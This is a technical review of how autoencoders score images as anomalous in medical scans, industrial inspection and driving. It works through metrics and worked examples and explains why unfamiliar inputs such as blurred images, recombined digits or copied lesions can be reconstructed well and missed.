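# Autoencoder-based anomaly detection in high-stakes imaging and how it fails on out-of-distribution inputs

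## How an autoencoder turns an image into an anomaly score

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that depart from a known normal pattern. In imaging, the input may be a brain scan, a photograph of a machined part or a frame from a car's camera, and the anomaly may be a tumour, a crack or an unfamiliar road. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it only on normal images, such as scans without visible disease, and expect it to rebuild new normal images closely and unfamiliar ones badly. They use the size of the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one as the anomaly score.

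Autoencoders are attractive because they can be trained without examples of the abnormality they are meant to find. A conventional detector trains on images in which specialists have outlined each lesion. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025), a review of 33 brain-imaging studies, describes the drawbacks: outlining is slow, specialists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, and the detector may fail on a kind of lesion absent from its training set. For rare conditions, there may not be enough examples to train on. *MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of thirty detection methods on seven medical datasets, notes that more than 7,000 rare diseases together affect over 30 million people in the United States, while each one affects fewer than 200,000.

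Somebody still has to decide what counts as normal, and the choice isn't always obvious. For skin images, Cai and colleagues treated ordinary moles as normal and six other categories of lesion as abnormal. For one of their brain datasets, the normal images were tumour-free slices from the scans of tumour patients. Terminology also varies. Brain-imaging researchers usually call training on healthy scans "unsupervised" because it uses no lesion labels. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, call this "semi-supervised" and keep "unsupervised" for data that may include unmarked anomalies among the normal cases.

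### From image to code and back

The network has two halves. The encoder f takes an image x and outputs a code z = f(x). The decoder g takes the code and outputs a rebuilt image x̂ = g(z) the same size as x. The narrowest layer, between the encoder and decoder, is called the bottleneck, and the number of values it holds is the latent dimension.

The standard design that Cai and colleagues used compresses a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 values, into 16 numbers. The encoder starts with four blocks of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each block halves the height and width, so the last one outputs a 4 by 4 grid with 64 values at every position. Two further layers reduce those 1,024 values to 16. The decoder, which mirrors the encoder, reconstructs the image from those 16 numbers alone.

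Training adjusts the weights of both halves until the reconstruction error over the normal training images is small. The usual measure is the mean squared error,

error(x) = (1/n) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where n is the number of pixels and xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j. Sixteen numbers cannot record 4,096 independent brightness values, so a low error is possible only if the network exploits regularities that the training images share (in brain scans, for instance, the rough symmetry of left and right). A tumour presumably breaks some of those regularities, and this is why the method might work.

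The user passes a new image through the network, with its weights fixed, and subtracts the output from the input. *Patch vs. Global Image-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in MR Brain Scans* (2021) treats the output as the normal counterpart of the input. In medicine it is usually called a pseudo-healthy reconstruction, an image in which plausible healthy tissue replaces diseased tissue. The difference at each pixel forms the residual map. *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) defines this map as r = |x − x̂|, while Cai and colleagues square the difference for their basic model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a probability distribution, which training keeps close to a fixed prior. It can also generate several reconstructions of one image, and the user then averages their residuals.

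The mean of the squared map is a single score for the image, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. One simple way to set the threshold is to run the model on normal images kept out of training and use the 95th percentile of their scores. About one in twenty later normal images will then raise a false alarm, provided they resemble the images used to set the threshold. But normal images provide no information about how many anomalies will score below the threshold, and Cai and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as an unresolved problem.

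### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, which are equally bright in every normal image. A bottleneck of one value is then enough to reconstruct normal images. The encoder computes the average, z = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the decoder copies it into both positions, x̂ = (z, z).

The autoencoder encodes the image (0.5, 0.5) as 0.5 and reconstructs it exactly, so the error is 0. It also encodes (0.2, 0.8) as 0.5, so it reconstructs that image as (0.5, 0.5) too. Each pixel is off by 0.3, and the mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.09)/2 = 0.09. In general, the error is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. A normal image with a little camera noise, such as (0.48, 0.52), scores 0.0004. With a threshold of 0.01, the detector flags any image whose two pixels differ by more than 0.2.

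The residual map can put the anomaly in the wrong place even when the image is correctly flagged. If the healthy image was (0.2, 0.2) and a lesion raised the right-hand pixel to 0.8, an ideal pseudo-healthy reconstruction would be (0.2, 0.2), with all the error on the right. The model instead returns (0.5, 0.5), which spreads the error evenly over both pixels, because the lesion also changes the code that the decoder uses to rebuild the healthy pixel.

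In the example, the normal images lie on a diagonal line in the plane, and the model replaces each image with the nearest point on that line. More generally, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that the best linear network with p hidden units projects every input onto the space spanned by the first p principal components, which are the directions along which the training data vary most. The mean squared error on a new image is its squared distance from that space divided by the number of pixels, or 0.18/2 in the example. Deep autoencoders have nonlinear layers, which can bend the flat space into a curved surface. The theorem no longer applies to them, but it is still useful to think of the error as a distance from a surface.

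### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1970s Teuvo Kohonen described a "novelty filter", which subtracts from a new pattern the part that a set of stored patterns can explain and outputs the rest. Bourlard and Kamp linked autoencoders to principal component analysis in 1988, a year before Baldi and Hornik's theorem. Costa and Moura (1995), in *Automatic assessment of scintmammographic images using a novelty filter*, applied Kohonen's filter to breast tumours in nuclear-medicine images. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (1995), trained an autoencoder on positive examples of a concept and classified new cases by how well it rebuilt them. Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995), in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, trained one on spectra from healthy electric motors and, in laboratory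 tests, found larger errors on a motor with a fault. Sakurada and Yairi showed in 2014 that nonlinear autoencoders could catch subtle anomalies in spacecraft telemetry that linear principal component analysis missed. Work on brain scans increased around 2018, when Baur, Wiestler and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Autoencoding Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, located multiple sclerosis lesions by comparing each scan slice with its reconstruction. They modelled entire two-dimensional slices, whereas earlier deep methods had modelled small patches.

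*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes an early use of reconstruction error in controlling a moving vehicle. Pomerleau took a small network that steered a test vehicle from a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and added a second set of outputs that reconstructed the image. Training took about three minutes of human driving. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street, the reconstruction error rose and fell with the steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. The system used the reconstruction error to set the vehicle's speed and to choose between networks trained for different roads. The correlation comes from a single stretch of road, and Pomerleau attributed the success partly to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations.

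Pomerleau used one minus the correlation between the image and its reconstruction as the score, instead of the mean squared error. Even in familiar situations, the two images sometimes differed in overall brightness and contrast, and such differences do not affect the correlation.

### Scoring an image and locating an anomaly

A residual map can show whether an image contains an anomaly and where the anomaly is. *Context-encoding Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, a 2018 paper on brain scans, says this ability to locate anomalies is why medical imaging relied almost exclusively on reconstruction at the time. A one-class classifier, which draws a boundary around normal data in a space of features, labels a scan as abnormal without showing where the anomaly is.

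A method that locates anomalies well may still be poor at identifying which images contain them, and vice versa. Suppose a lesion covers ten pixels of a 64 by 64 image, with a squared error of 0.25 per pixel against a background of 0.001. The lesion's error is 250 times the background on the residual map, but it adds only about 0.0006 to the image's mean error, bringing it to about 0.0016. A healthy scan with a background error of 0.002 would score higher. *Patch vs. Global Image-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in MR Brain Scans* derives a score for each region of the brain from the residual map, which is a compromise between scoring each pixel and scoring the whole image.

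A brain scan is a stack of slices, so researchers may score each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), each slice or each patient. Mahé and colleagues warn that results at these levels measure different things and cannot be compared directly. Slice scores can also be misleading. In the tumour dataset BraTS2021, central slices show more brain and also more tumours, so a score that only tracked the amount of visible anatomy would appear to detect disease. Cai and colleagues therefore use that dataset mainly to test how well methods locate tumours.

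### Measuring how well the alarm works

Suppose a model scores eight images. The three anomalous ones score 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02, and the five normal ones score 0.03, 0.01, 0.008, 0.004 and 0.002. With a threshold of 0.025, the model flags three images. One is a false positive (the normal image at 0.03), and the model misses the anomaly at 0.02, a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.015 would also flag that anomaly, but the false positive would remain.

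Two measures avoid choosing a threshold:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one. There are 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs here, and the anomalous image wins 14 of them, which gives 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Average precision goes down the ranking from the highest score and notes, at each anomaly, what share of the images so far are anomalous. Here the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, with an average of 0.92.

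AUROC and average precision diverge when anomalies are rare. If each normal image is replaced by a hundred with the same score, so that there are three anomalies among 500 normal images, the AUROC is still 0.93 but the average precision falls to 0.68. The threshold of 0.025 now flags 102 images, only two of which are anomalies. Screening is much closer to this second case, as is scoring individual pixels, because most pixels are healthy. Cai and colleagues omit the pixel-level AUROC for that reason.

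The Dice score is the usual measure of how accurately a map locates a lesion. It is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a lesion covers 20 pixels and the thresholded map marks 30, of which 15 are correct, the score is 2 × 15/(30 + 20) = 0.6. This map misses 5 pixels and wrongly marks 15. A map that makes the same errors on a 500-pixel lesion scores 0.98, so Dice scores for small and large lesions are hard to compare.

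Dice also needs a threshold, and many published values use the one that gives the highest score on the test set. A hospital couldn't choose its threshold this way, because it would have to fix it before knowing which pixels are anomalous. Cai and colleagues report this best possible Dice score and label it as such. Mahé and colleagues found the same practice in several of the studies they reviewed, and regard the results as optimistic upper bounds.

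A high AUROC may also have little to do with detecting disease. In the split of the endoscopy dataset Hyper-Kvasir used by earlier studies, every normal image had a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal images had a black one or none. Cai and colleagues' plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.995 on this split. On OCT2017, a set of retinal scans, it reached 0.964, compared with the 0.830 an earlier paper had reported for a plain autoencoder. Differences in implementation alone can evidently change the AUROC by as much as the improvements reported for new methods.

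### What has to be true for the alarm to work

The case for the method rests on three premises:

1. The model rebuilds normal images well, including normal images that it did not meet in training.
2. The model rebuilds anomalies badly.
3. Nothing except an anomaly raises the error.

Training directly reduces reconstruction error only on normal images, and a network of limited size still leaves some error on healthy tissue. Training does not penalise the network for rebuilding an anomaly well. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders can rebuild some inputs perfectly at any distance from the normal data, and they observe similar failures in nonlinear ones.

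Whether only anomalies raise the error depends as much on the conditions of use as on the network. In the two-pixel example, if a new camera brightens the right-hand pixel by 0.3, a normal scene becomes (0.5, 0.8), scores 0.0225 and sets off the alarm.

An anomaly is a departure from normal that the user wants flagged, such as a lesion or a defect. A benign variation is a difference from the training images that the user does not want flagged, such as one caused by a different scanner or an older patient. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image does not come from the distribution that produced the training images, for whatever reason. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training images and the images seen in use, as would occur if a hospital replaced its scanner.

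Whether a variation is an anomaly or benign depends only on the user's purpose, which the error formula doesn't include. A scan can show an anomaly and a benign variation at once, as when a patient with a tumour is imaged on a new scanner. An anomaly can also be in-distribution. If a disease brightened both pixels from 0.4 to 0.6, the result would be identical to a healthy image of brightness 0.6, and any score computed from the image alone would be the same for both.

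## Why some unfamiliar images are reconstructed well

Training does not penalise an autoencoder for reconstructing anomalies well, so some anomalies may get a low error. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) use the term "outlier reconstruction" for cases where an image lies outside the training distribution but its error falls below the threshold. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes an ideal case in which the error is higher where training data are sparser.

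An unfamiliar image can have a low reconstruction error for several reasons. It may lie beyond the normal images in a direction that the model preserves, or in a gap between two groups of normal images. It may also combine familiar parts in a new way, or be simple enough to reconstruct easily.

### Zero error far from all training data

Bouman and Heskes prove the most extreme version of the failure, first for principal component analysis. Treat each image as a row x of n pixel values, with the average training image already subtracted. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are the first d principal components. Multiplying x by V gives a code of d numbers, and multiplying the code by the transpose Vᵀ gives the reconstruction:

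x̂ = x V Vᵀ.

The columns of V have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Now pick any d numbers c and construct the image a = c Vᵀ. Its reconstruction is

â = a V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a,

so its error is exactly zero. The argument puts no limit on the size of c.

The image a can also be far from every training image. We project the training images onto the flat surface that the principal components span, place a at a projection on the outer edge of the group, and move it outwards along the surface. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from a training image to a is the squared distance from the training image to the surface plus the squared distance along the surface from its projection to a. The second distance grows without limit as a moves out, while the reconstruction error of a stays at zero.

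A linear autoencoder trained to the optimum behaves the same way. Its encoder has weights V C and its decoder has weights C⁻¹ Vᵀ, where C is some invertible matrix. Their product is V Vᵀ, as before, because C and C⁻¹ cancel. If the average image was not subtracted beforehand, the network's bias terms subtract it, and the surface passes through the average image instead of zero.

In the two-pixel example, the surface is the diagonal line. The image (5, 5) has the code 5, and the decoder returns (5, 5) with no error, although every training image has brightness values between 0 and 1. A camera that stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 can't output (5, 5), which limits how far a real image can be from the training images. But the failure also occurs within that scale. Suppose all the training images had brightness values between 0.4 and 0.6. A covered lens gives (0, 0) and an overexposed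 frame gives (1, 1). Both score 0, which is lower than the 0.0004 of the normal but slightly noisy image (0.48, 0.52).

The proof applies to images that lie exactly on the surface. With 4,096 pixels and a code of 16 numbers, almost any image chosen at random lies well away from the surface. How often real anomalies come close to it therefore has to be measured, and depends on what they look like.

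### Beyond the edge of the data and across the gaps

Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, such a network computes a single linear function plus a constant. As inputs move further from the training data, units eventually stop switching on or off, and the network is linear from there on. Bouman and Heskes argue that the zero-error directions of the linear case can then return. In the two-pixel autoencoder, for example, a ReLU encoder that outputs the average brightness when it is positive still gives (5, 5) the code 5.

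The evidence for deeper ReLU networks comes from experiments rather than a proof. Small networks that compressed each point to a single value were trained on 100 points scattered around a centre in the plane. They reconstructed some points well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the data occupied. Data along a curved band produced even larger areas of low error outside the data, and a bigger network did not remove them. In some directions the error did grow with distance, though slowly, because the encoder and decoder need not match outside the training data.

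Autoencoders with sigmoid units are less likely to reconstruct inputs far from the training data well. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1 and flattens out at both ends, so a decoder made of sigmoid units cannot keep matching inputs as they move further from the data. In the experiment with a single cluster, the well-reconstructed area ended close to the outermost data points. Bouman and Heskes extend this result to other activation functions based on smoothness, grouping smooth functions with the sigmoid and functions with a kink with the ReLU. The difference probably comes from the flattening rather than the smoothness, because softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, is also nearly linear for large positive inputs.

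Deep networks of sigmoid units are hard to train because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. A common compromise for images is to use ReLU units in the hidden layers and a sigmoid at the output, which keeps every output pixel between 0 and 1. The autoencoder then cannot accurately reconstruct images with pixel values outside that range, but very many unfamiliar images lie within it, and the autoencoder may still reconstruct some of them well.

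Sigmoid networks did fail when the data formed two clusters. Bouman and Heskes found a strip between the clusters where the error was lower than for many of the normal points. Yoon and colleagues trained on two separate patches of data with a one-value code, and points midway between the patches had smaller errors than some of the training points. Because the decoder is continuous, its output must trace an unbroken path across the gap as the code moves from one cluster's value to the other's, and inputs near that path may have a low error.

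Particle physicists have met this problem when using autoencoders to look for unexpected collision events. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) describes how networks interpolate across gaps in the training data and so reconstruct rare events well. It also describes the opposite error, in which normal points look anomalous. If the normal data form a closed loop and the code is a single number, a continuous encoder can't lay the loop along a line without cutting it somewhere, so some normal points near the cut get a high error. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) tests codes whose shape matches that of the data to avoid this problem.

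### A search for missed images

Bouman and Heskes next looked for the failure in an image model. They used MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and treated a few of the digits as normal. Their autoencoder had two convolutional layers on each side of a two-value bottleneck. A bottleneck this narrow rules out one common explanation, that the network has learned to copy any input.

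The code had only two values, so they could map reconstruction error across the entire code space. They decoded each point on a grid into an image, put that image through the autoencoder and recorded the error. When 4, 5 and 7 were the normal digits, they found an area of low error outside the region that held the codes of the training images. The image decoded from this area shares some features with the training digits but isn't recognisable as any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. When 0 and 1 were the normal digits, the low-error area lay on the border between the two classes, and the decoded image was a mixture of them. Its error was 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed training image.

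Errors above 1 can't be averages over pixels with values between 0 and 1, so these figures must be on some other scale. The ratio is the informative part, at about 600 in the first case and 70 in the second.

Even the ratios are biased in favor of the constructed images, because the decoder generated those images and they contain nothing it cannot generate. Real handwriting always has some detail that two numbers cannot record, and a photograph of an unfamiliar object would too. It would be surprising if a real anomaly scored as low as 0.014.

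Bouman and Heskes also had to search for these images and did not find them in every run. The result depended on the random seed and the choice of digits. In some runs, an area of low error vanished after one epoch (a pass through the training images) and came back after the next. One such area, at the edge of the 1s, contained slanted 1s, which most users would want the model to accept.

The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary image model can have severe blind spots, but it does not measure how often a camera or scanner would produce an image that falls into one. I would still not dismiss the experiment when assessing a safety-critical system.

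An attacker could run the same search. A user who has only normal images cannot tell from the training error whether a model has such areas, so Bouman and Heskes advise users to search their own models first. For codes too large for a grid search, they suggest using an optimiser to search for the worst case.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Autoencoders can also fail on ordinary images such as handwritten digits. For each MNIST digit, Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on the other nine and measured how well reconstruction error detected the one left out. The AUROC averaged 0.677. It was 0.902 for 8, close to chance for 7 and 9, and 0.131 for 1. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the network usually reconstructed the unfamiliar 1s better than the digits it had trained on.

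Researchers suspect that the network rebuilds each part of an image separately and cannot check whether the parts belong together. Different digits share strokes and curves, and a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. A test with half digits supports this explanation. A network trained on all ten digits was barely better than chance at separating half digits from whole ones, with an AUROC of 0.523.

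*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric account of such failures. Suppose that images have four pixels and that normal images take one of two forms, (a, b, 0, 0) or (a, 0, c, 0). In every normal image, the fourth pixel is dark, and so is either the second or the third.

A linear model reconstructs the sum of two images as the sum of their reconstructions. If it reconstructs every normal image exactly, including (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), it must also reconstruct their sum, (0, 1, 1, 0), exactly. This image isn't normal, because its second and third pixels are both bright, yet its error is zero. The model can still detect a bright fourth pixel. If it projects each input onto the nearest image it can produce, it reconstructs (0, 0, 0, 1) as (0, 0, 0, 0), with a mean squared error of 0.25.

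Yamaç and colleagues call the set of all normal images the "union" and the smallest flat space that contains it the "join". In the example, the join consists of all images with a dark fourth pixel. "Join blindness" is the failure to detect anomalies that lie in the join but outside the union. If a model's outputs fill the join and all the anomalies lie in it, normal and anomalous images all score zero, so the AUROC is 0.5.

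A nonlinear model can avoid this. If its outputs were limited to the two normal kinds, it would turn (0, 1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 0), with an error of 0.25. On toy data with two normal groups, Yamaç and colleagues found that a linear autoencoder with a two-value code had an AUROC of 0.456, while a ReLU autoencoder with a code of the same size reached 1.000. However, reconstruction training doesn't encourage a network to limit its outputs in this way. The theory also assumes that a model returns the nearest image it can produce, which real autoencoders do only approximately.

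To test on real images, Yamaç and colleagues returned to MNIST, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits. They put a second autoencoder inside the first and trained it on the first one's codes. They then checked both the image's reconstruction error and how much the second autoencoder changed the code. They set the thresholds so that the two checks together flagged about 5% of normal images. The table compares the results for reconstruction error alone with those of Yoon and colleagues.

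| Digit | AUROC when the other nine digits are normal (Yoon and colleagues) | Share flagged when 4, 5 and 7 are normal (Yamaç and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 | 95.2% |
| 1 | 0.131 | 12.3% |
| 2 | 0.843 | 96.5% |
| 3 | 0.734 | 82.7% |
| 4 | 0.661 | 1.7% (false alarms) |
| 5 | 0.755 | 5.0% (false alarms) |
| 6 | 0.844 | 58.1% |
| 7 | 0.542 | 2.3% (false alarms) |
| 8 | 0.902 | 87.6% |
| 9 | 0.537 | 10.1% |

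The reconstruction error missed nearly nine in ten of the 1s and 9s. This is not apparent from an overall score, since every variant that Yamaç and colleagues tried with these normal digits had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 over all the anomalous digits together.

Join blindness fits the 1s fairly well. A 1 is little more than the upright stroke of a 4 or a 7, and the code check flagged 57.6% of the 1s, so the codes of many 1s did differ from normal ones. It fits the 9s less well, since the code check flagged only 4.9% of them and 87% passed both checks. Many handwritten 9s differ from a 4 only in having a closed top, so they may be so close to a normal digit that excluding new combinations wouldn't help.

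Recombination can't fully explain the 1s either. It would let a network reconstruct a 1 about as well as a normal digit, which would give an AUROC near 0.5, but Yoon and colleagues measured 0.131. The 1s are probably also reconstructed well because they contain very little ink, which leaves less room for error.

### Images that are easier than the normal ones

Plain images make the effect of simplicity much clearer. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on uniform grey images. The AUROC was 0.006, meaning that a grey image almost always had a lower anomaly score than a CIFAR-10 photograph. The AUROC for photographs of house numbers was 0.175. The same network detected random noise perfectly, so its training had not simply failed.

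The network trained on MNIST detected grey images well, with an AUROC of 0.934. A network trained on photographs does worse because its normal images contain texture that it cannot fully reproduce. They always leave a sizeable reconstruction error, while a flat grey square leaves hardly any.

Blur has a similar effect. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp, high-quality photographs and found that it reconstructed heavily blurred ones better than clean ones, with a mean squared error about nine times smaller at the strongest blur. Its AUROC averaged 0.133 over seven blur tests. A plain autoencoder reconstructed clean and blurred photographs almost equally well, and its AUROC averaged 0.568. On underwater photographs it averaged 0.295. Either model would give little warning of a smeared lens, and the VAE would rate the smeared picture as more normal than a clean one.

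### Chest X-rays, other body parts and lung disease

The digit and photograph experiments do not show whether medical models fail in the same way. Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel (2022), in *What do we learn?*, tested this with two tasks, one easy and one hard. For the easy task, they trained several kinds of autoencoder on chest X-rays and then gave them CT scans of the chest, abdomen and head, X-rays of hands, MRI scans of breasts, and MNIST digits. If an autoencoder could produce only chest X-rays, it would turn an X-ray of a hand into something like a chest X-ray.

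Two of the models, a "spatial" autoencoder and a denoising autoencoder, largely copied whatever images they received. The spatial autoencoder's code is a small grid that preserves the layout of the image, while the denoising autoencoder learns to remove artificial noise from its input. A classifier that could tell the image types apart gave the spatial model's reconstructions of foreign images an average confidence of only 0.15 of being chest X-rays. Other models, including the VAE, produced blurred images instead of copies.

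Yet the spatial autoencoder's reconstruction error detected the foreign images very well, with an AUROC of 0.920 for chest CT and at least 0.994 for every other type. AUROC can be high even when the foreign images are reconstructed well, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every chest X-ray had an error of 0.0010 and every hand image an error of 0.0012, both sets of reconstructions would look perfect and the AUROC would be 1.

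For the hard task, Bercea and colleagues trained the models on 8,154 chest X-rays without disease and tested them on healthy images and on images from patients with COVID-19 or lung opacity (cloudy areas in the lung). The spatial autoencoder's AUROC fell to 0.559 for COVID-19 and 0.562 for lung opacity. To catch 95% of the COVID-19 cases, a user would have had to flag 94.9% of the healthy images as well. The example images show that this happened because the model copied diseased areas, and even implanted medical devices, along with the rest of the image. The VAE did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.448 for COVID-19 and 0.397 for lung opacity, partly because its blurred reconstructions left large errors on healthy structures such as ribs.

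### Detecting the right images for the wrong reason

Bercea and colleagues suggest that the high scores on the easy task may have come from differences in brightness range or background. A hand on a black background may leave a slightly larger error than a chest that fills the frame, even if the network reconstructs both equally well. One could test this by matching the brightness and background of the foreign images to those of chest X-rays and checking whether the AUROC stays high.

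If this explanation is right, the alarm was correct but had little to do with unfamiliar anatomy. A hospital that only wants to catch hand X-rays filed under "chest" could still use the spatial autoencoder, as long as hands keep differing from chests in the same way. But an AUROC of 0.99 on hands is not evidence that the model can find disease. Lung disease changes part of an image and leaves its background and most of its brightness values alone, so the cue that distinguished the hands is missing. A change in exposure can also produce that cue when there is no disease.

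Such cues are unreliable even for images of the wrong kind. The VAE detected hands with an AUROC of 0.994 but chest CT scans with only 0.140, so it usually scored a CT scan as more normal than a chest X-ray. Bercea and colleagues point out that the CT images are generally smoother, which lowers their reconstruction error, much as blur did for the photographs.

The denoising autoencoder copied unfamiliar images, yet it detected COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.951, the best result of any model in the comparison. It had learned to remove artificial noise, and it removed some of the disease as though it were noise. Bercea and colleagues regard this as closer to supervised learning than to learning what a healthy lung looks like. In one patient whose left lung was almost entirely diseased, the abnormality did not resemble the noise, and the model missed it. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2023) later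 warned that denoising autoencoders may also miss atrophy in brain scans, because lost tissue adds nothing to the image for the network to remove.

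## How much information the bottleneck should let through

Several of the networks described so far copied unfamiliar content into their output. They may have learned to copy any input, in which case a narrower bottleneck would be the natural remedy. Researchers disagree about whether this explanation is right and how narrow the bottleneck has to be.

### The "identical shortcut"

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) called this behaviour the "identical shortcut". The researchers trained each network on all 15 kinds of industrial objects and surfaces in MVTec-AD, a set of photographs. The networks reconstructed pretrained features (the internal representations of a network trained earlier on other images) instead of pixels. As training continued, the error on normal images became extremely small, but the AUROC rose to a peak and then fell sharply.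 When the researchers turned the reconstructed features back into pictures, the defects were still visible.

They explained this with a single layer that computes y = xw + b and has as many outputs as inputs. If w becomes the identity matrix and b becomes zero, the layer returns every input unchanged, and the training error is zero. Fifteen kinds of object are hard to model, so copying may be the easier solution for training to find. When they trained a separate fully connected network for each kind, the AUROC kept rising as the error fell, which supports this explanation.

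The shortcut is still a concern in recent papers. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls it a fundamental challenge for reconstruction methods, and *BoRAD* (2026) describes it as a "near-identity channel" that can form when a network has too much capacity.

However, the networks in You and colleagues' paper can't have learned to copy every possible input exactly, because they first reduced the 272 feature values at each position in the image to 256, and the convolutional network narrowed these further to 128. Such a network can still copy the inputs it receives almost exactly, because real feature values are correlated. The code was also much larger than is usual for medical autoencoders. A 14 by 14 grid with 256 values at each position holds about 50,000 numbers, compared with 16 in the standard design described earlier.

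### What the proof rules out

*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) calls the shortcut explanation wrong because it ignores the size of the code. The paper's first proposition states that the network cannot copy every input if the code holds fewer than half as many values as each of the layers on either side of it.

The proof treats the bottleneck as two linear layers. The first multiplies its D inputs by a matrix W₁ to produce the code, and the second multiplies the code by a matrix W₂ to produce D outputs. An exact copy requires

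W₁W₂ = I,

where I is the D by D identity matrix. This gives D² equations, one for each entry of I, and the two matrices contain 2Dd unknown weights. Cai and colleagues reason that a solution requires at least as many unknowns as equations, so d must be at least D/2.

The conclusion is true, but counting equations doesn't prove it. A system can have more equations than unknowns and still have a solution, as x = 1 and 2x = 2 do. Counting also misses cases where copying is impossible. In the two-pixel example, D is 2 and d is 1, so there are four equations and four unknowns. If the encoder weights are p and q and the decoder weights are r and s, an exact copy needs pr = 1, qs = 1, ps = 0 and qr = 0. The first two equations require all four weights to be nonzero, so ps and qr can't be zero.

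The general obstacle to exact copying is rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix preserves. The bottleneck holds only d numbers, so the rank of W₁W₂ is at most d. The identity matrix has rank D, so exact copying is impossible whenever d is smaller than D, not just when it is smaller than D/2. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *ShortcutBreaker* and call the original reasoning flawed. They also misread the proposition as guaranteeing that copying is possible once d reaches D/2.

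Tang and colleagues use derivatives to extend the argument to nonlinear layers. If an encoder f and a decoder g satisfy g(f(x)) = x for every x, the product of their matrices of partial derivatives must be the identity matrix, so the same limit on rank applies. ReLU layers have no derivatives at their kinks, but they are linear between them, so the argument holds within each linear piece. This extension is needed because Cai and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the ReLU units in the bottleneck of the networks they tested.

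Those networks also reduced each image from 4,096 pixels to 1,024 values before the bottleneck, so they could not have copied every image, whatever the size of the code. Cai and colleagues report that the error on chest X-rays fell as the code grew to 512 values, then levelled off, and they take this as support for the half-width limit. But a code of 1,024 values can carry more information than one of 512, so the levelling off probably reflects the limits of training or of the other layers.

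More importantly, a network that cannot copy every possible image, such as random noise, can still rebuild every lesion that patients have. Suppose that normal images and lesions together vary in 200 independent directions. A linear network with D = 1,024 and a code of 300 values has room for all 200 and could return every lesion unchanged, although 300 is well below half of 1,024. Bouman and Heskes found that even a network with a code of two values can have very low errors on unfamiliar images.

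Cai and colleagues accept that networks with small codes still reconstruct some abnormal regions, which they attribute to generalisation. In *MedIAnomaly*, they describe the problem as unresolved. Their disagreement with You and colleagues is therefore partly about words, because both groups saw networks reproduce anomalies but differ on whether to call it copying.

A bottleneck can help even though the theoretical threshold matters little. Tang and colleagues tested this on Real-IAD, which contains 30 kinds of industrial object. Without a bottleneck, a feature-reconstruction network gave normal images an average score of 0.024 and defective ones 0.029, but its AUROC was still 0.847. In a later version of the network, a narrow bottleneck raised the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.895, and adding random noise inside the bottleneck raised it to 0.908. The exact width made little difference. When the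 team shrank the features by a factor of 2 to 10 at each step, the AUROC stayed between 0.897 and 0.908.

### What the code should contain

The second proposition of Cai and colleagues concerns what the code contains. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) is the average amount of information, in bits, needed to identify an image X. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits that the code Z reveals about X. With Xₙ for a normal image and Xₐ for an abnormal one, the argument runs as follows:

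1. An abnormal image is a healthy image with a lesion added. It contains all the information in the healthy image, H(Xₙ), plus the information that describes the lesion.
2. The decoder receives only the code, so its output cannot contain more information about the input than the code does.
3. A normal image should come back unchanged. The code must therefore carry all of its information: I(Xₙ; Z) = H(Xₙ).
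4. An abnormal image should come back as its healthy version. The code should carry the healthy part and nothing about the lesion: I(Xₐ; Z) = H(Xₙ).

Ordinary training doesn't enforce the last of these conditions, so Cai and colleagues propose reducing the entropy of the code until it matches that of the normal images.

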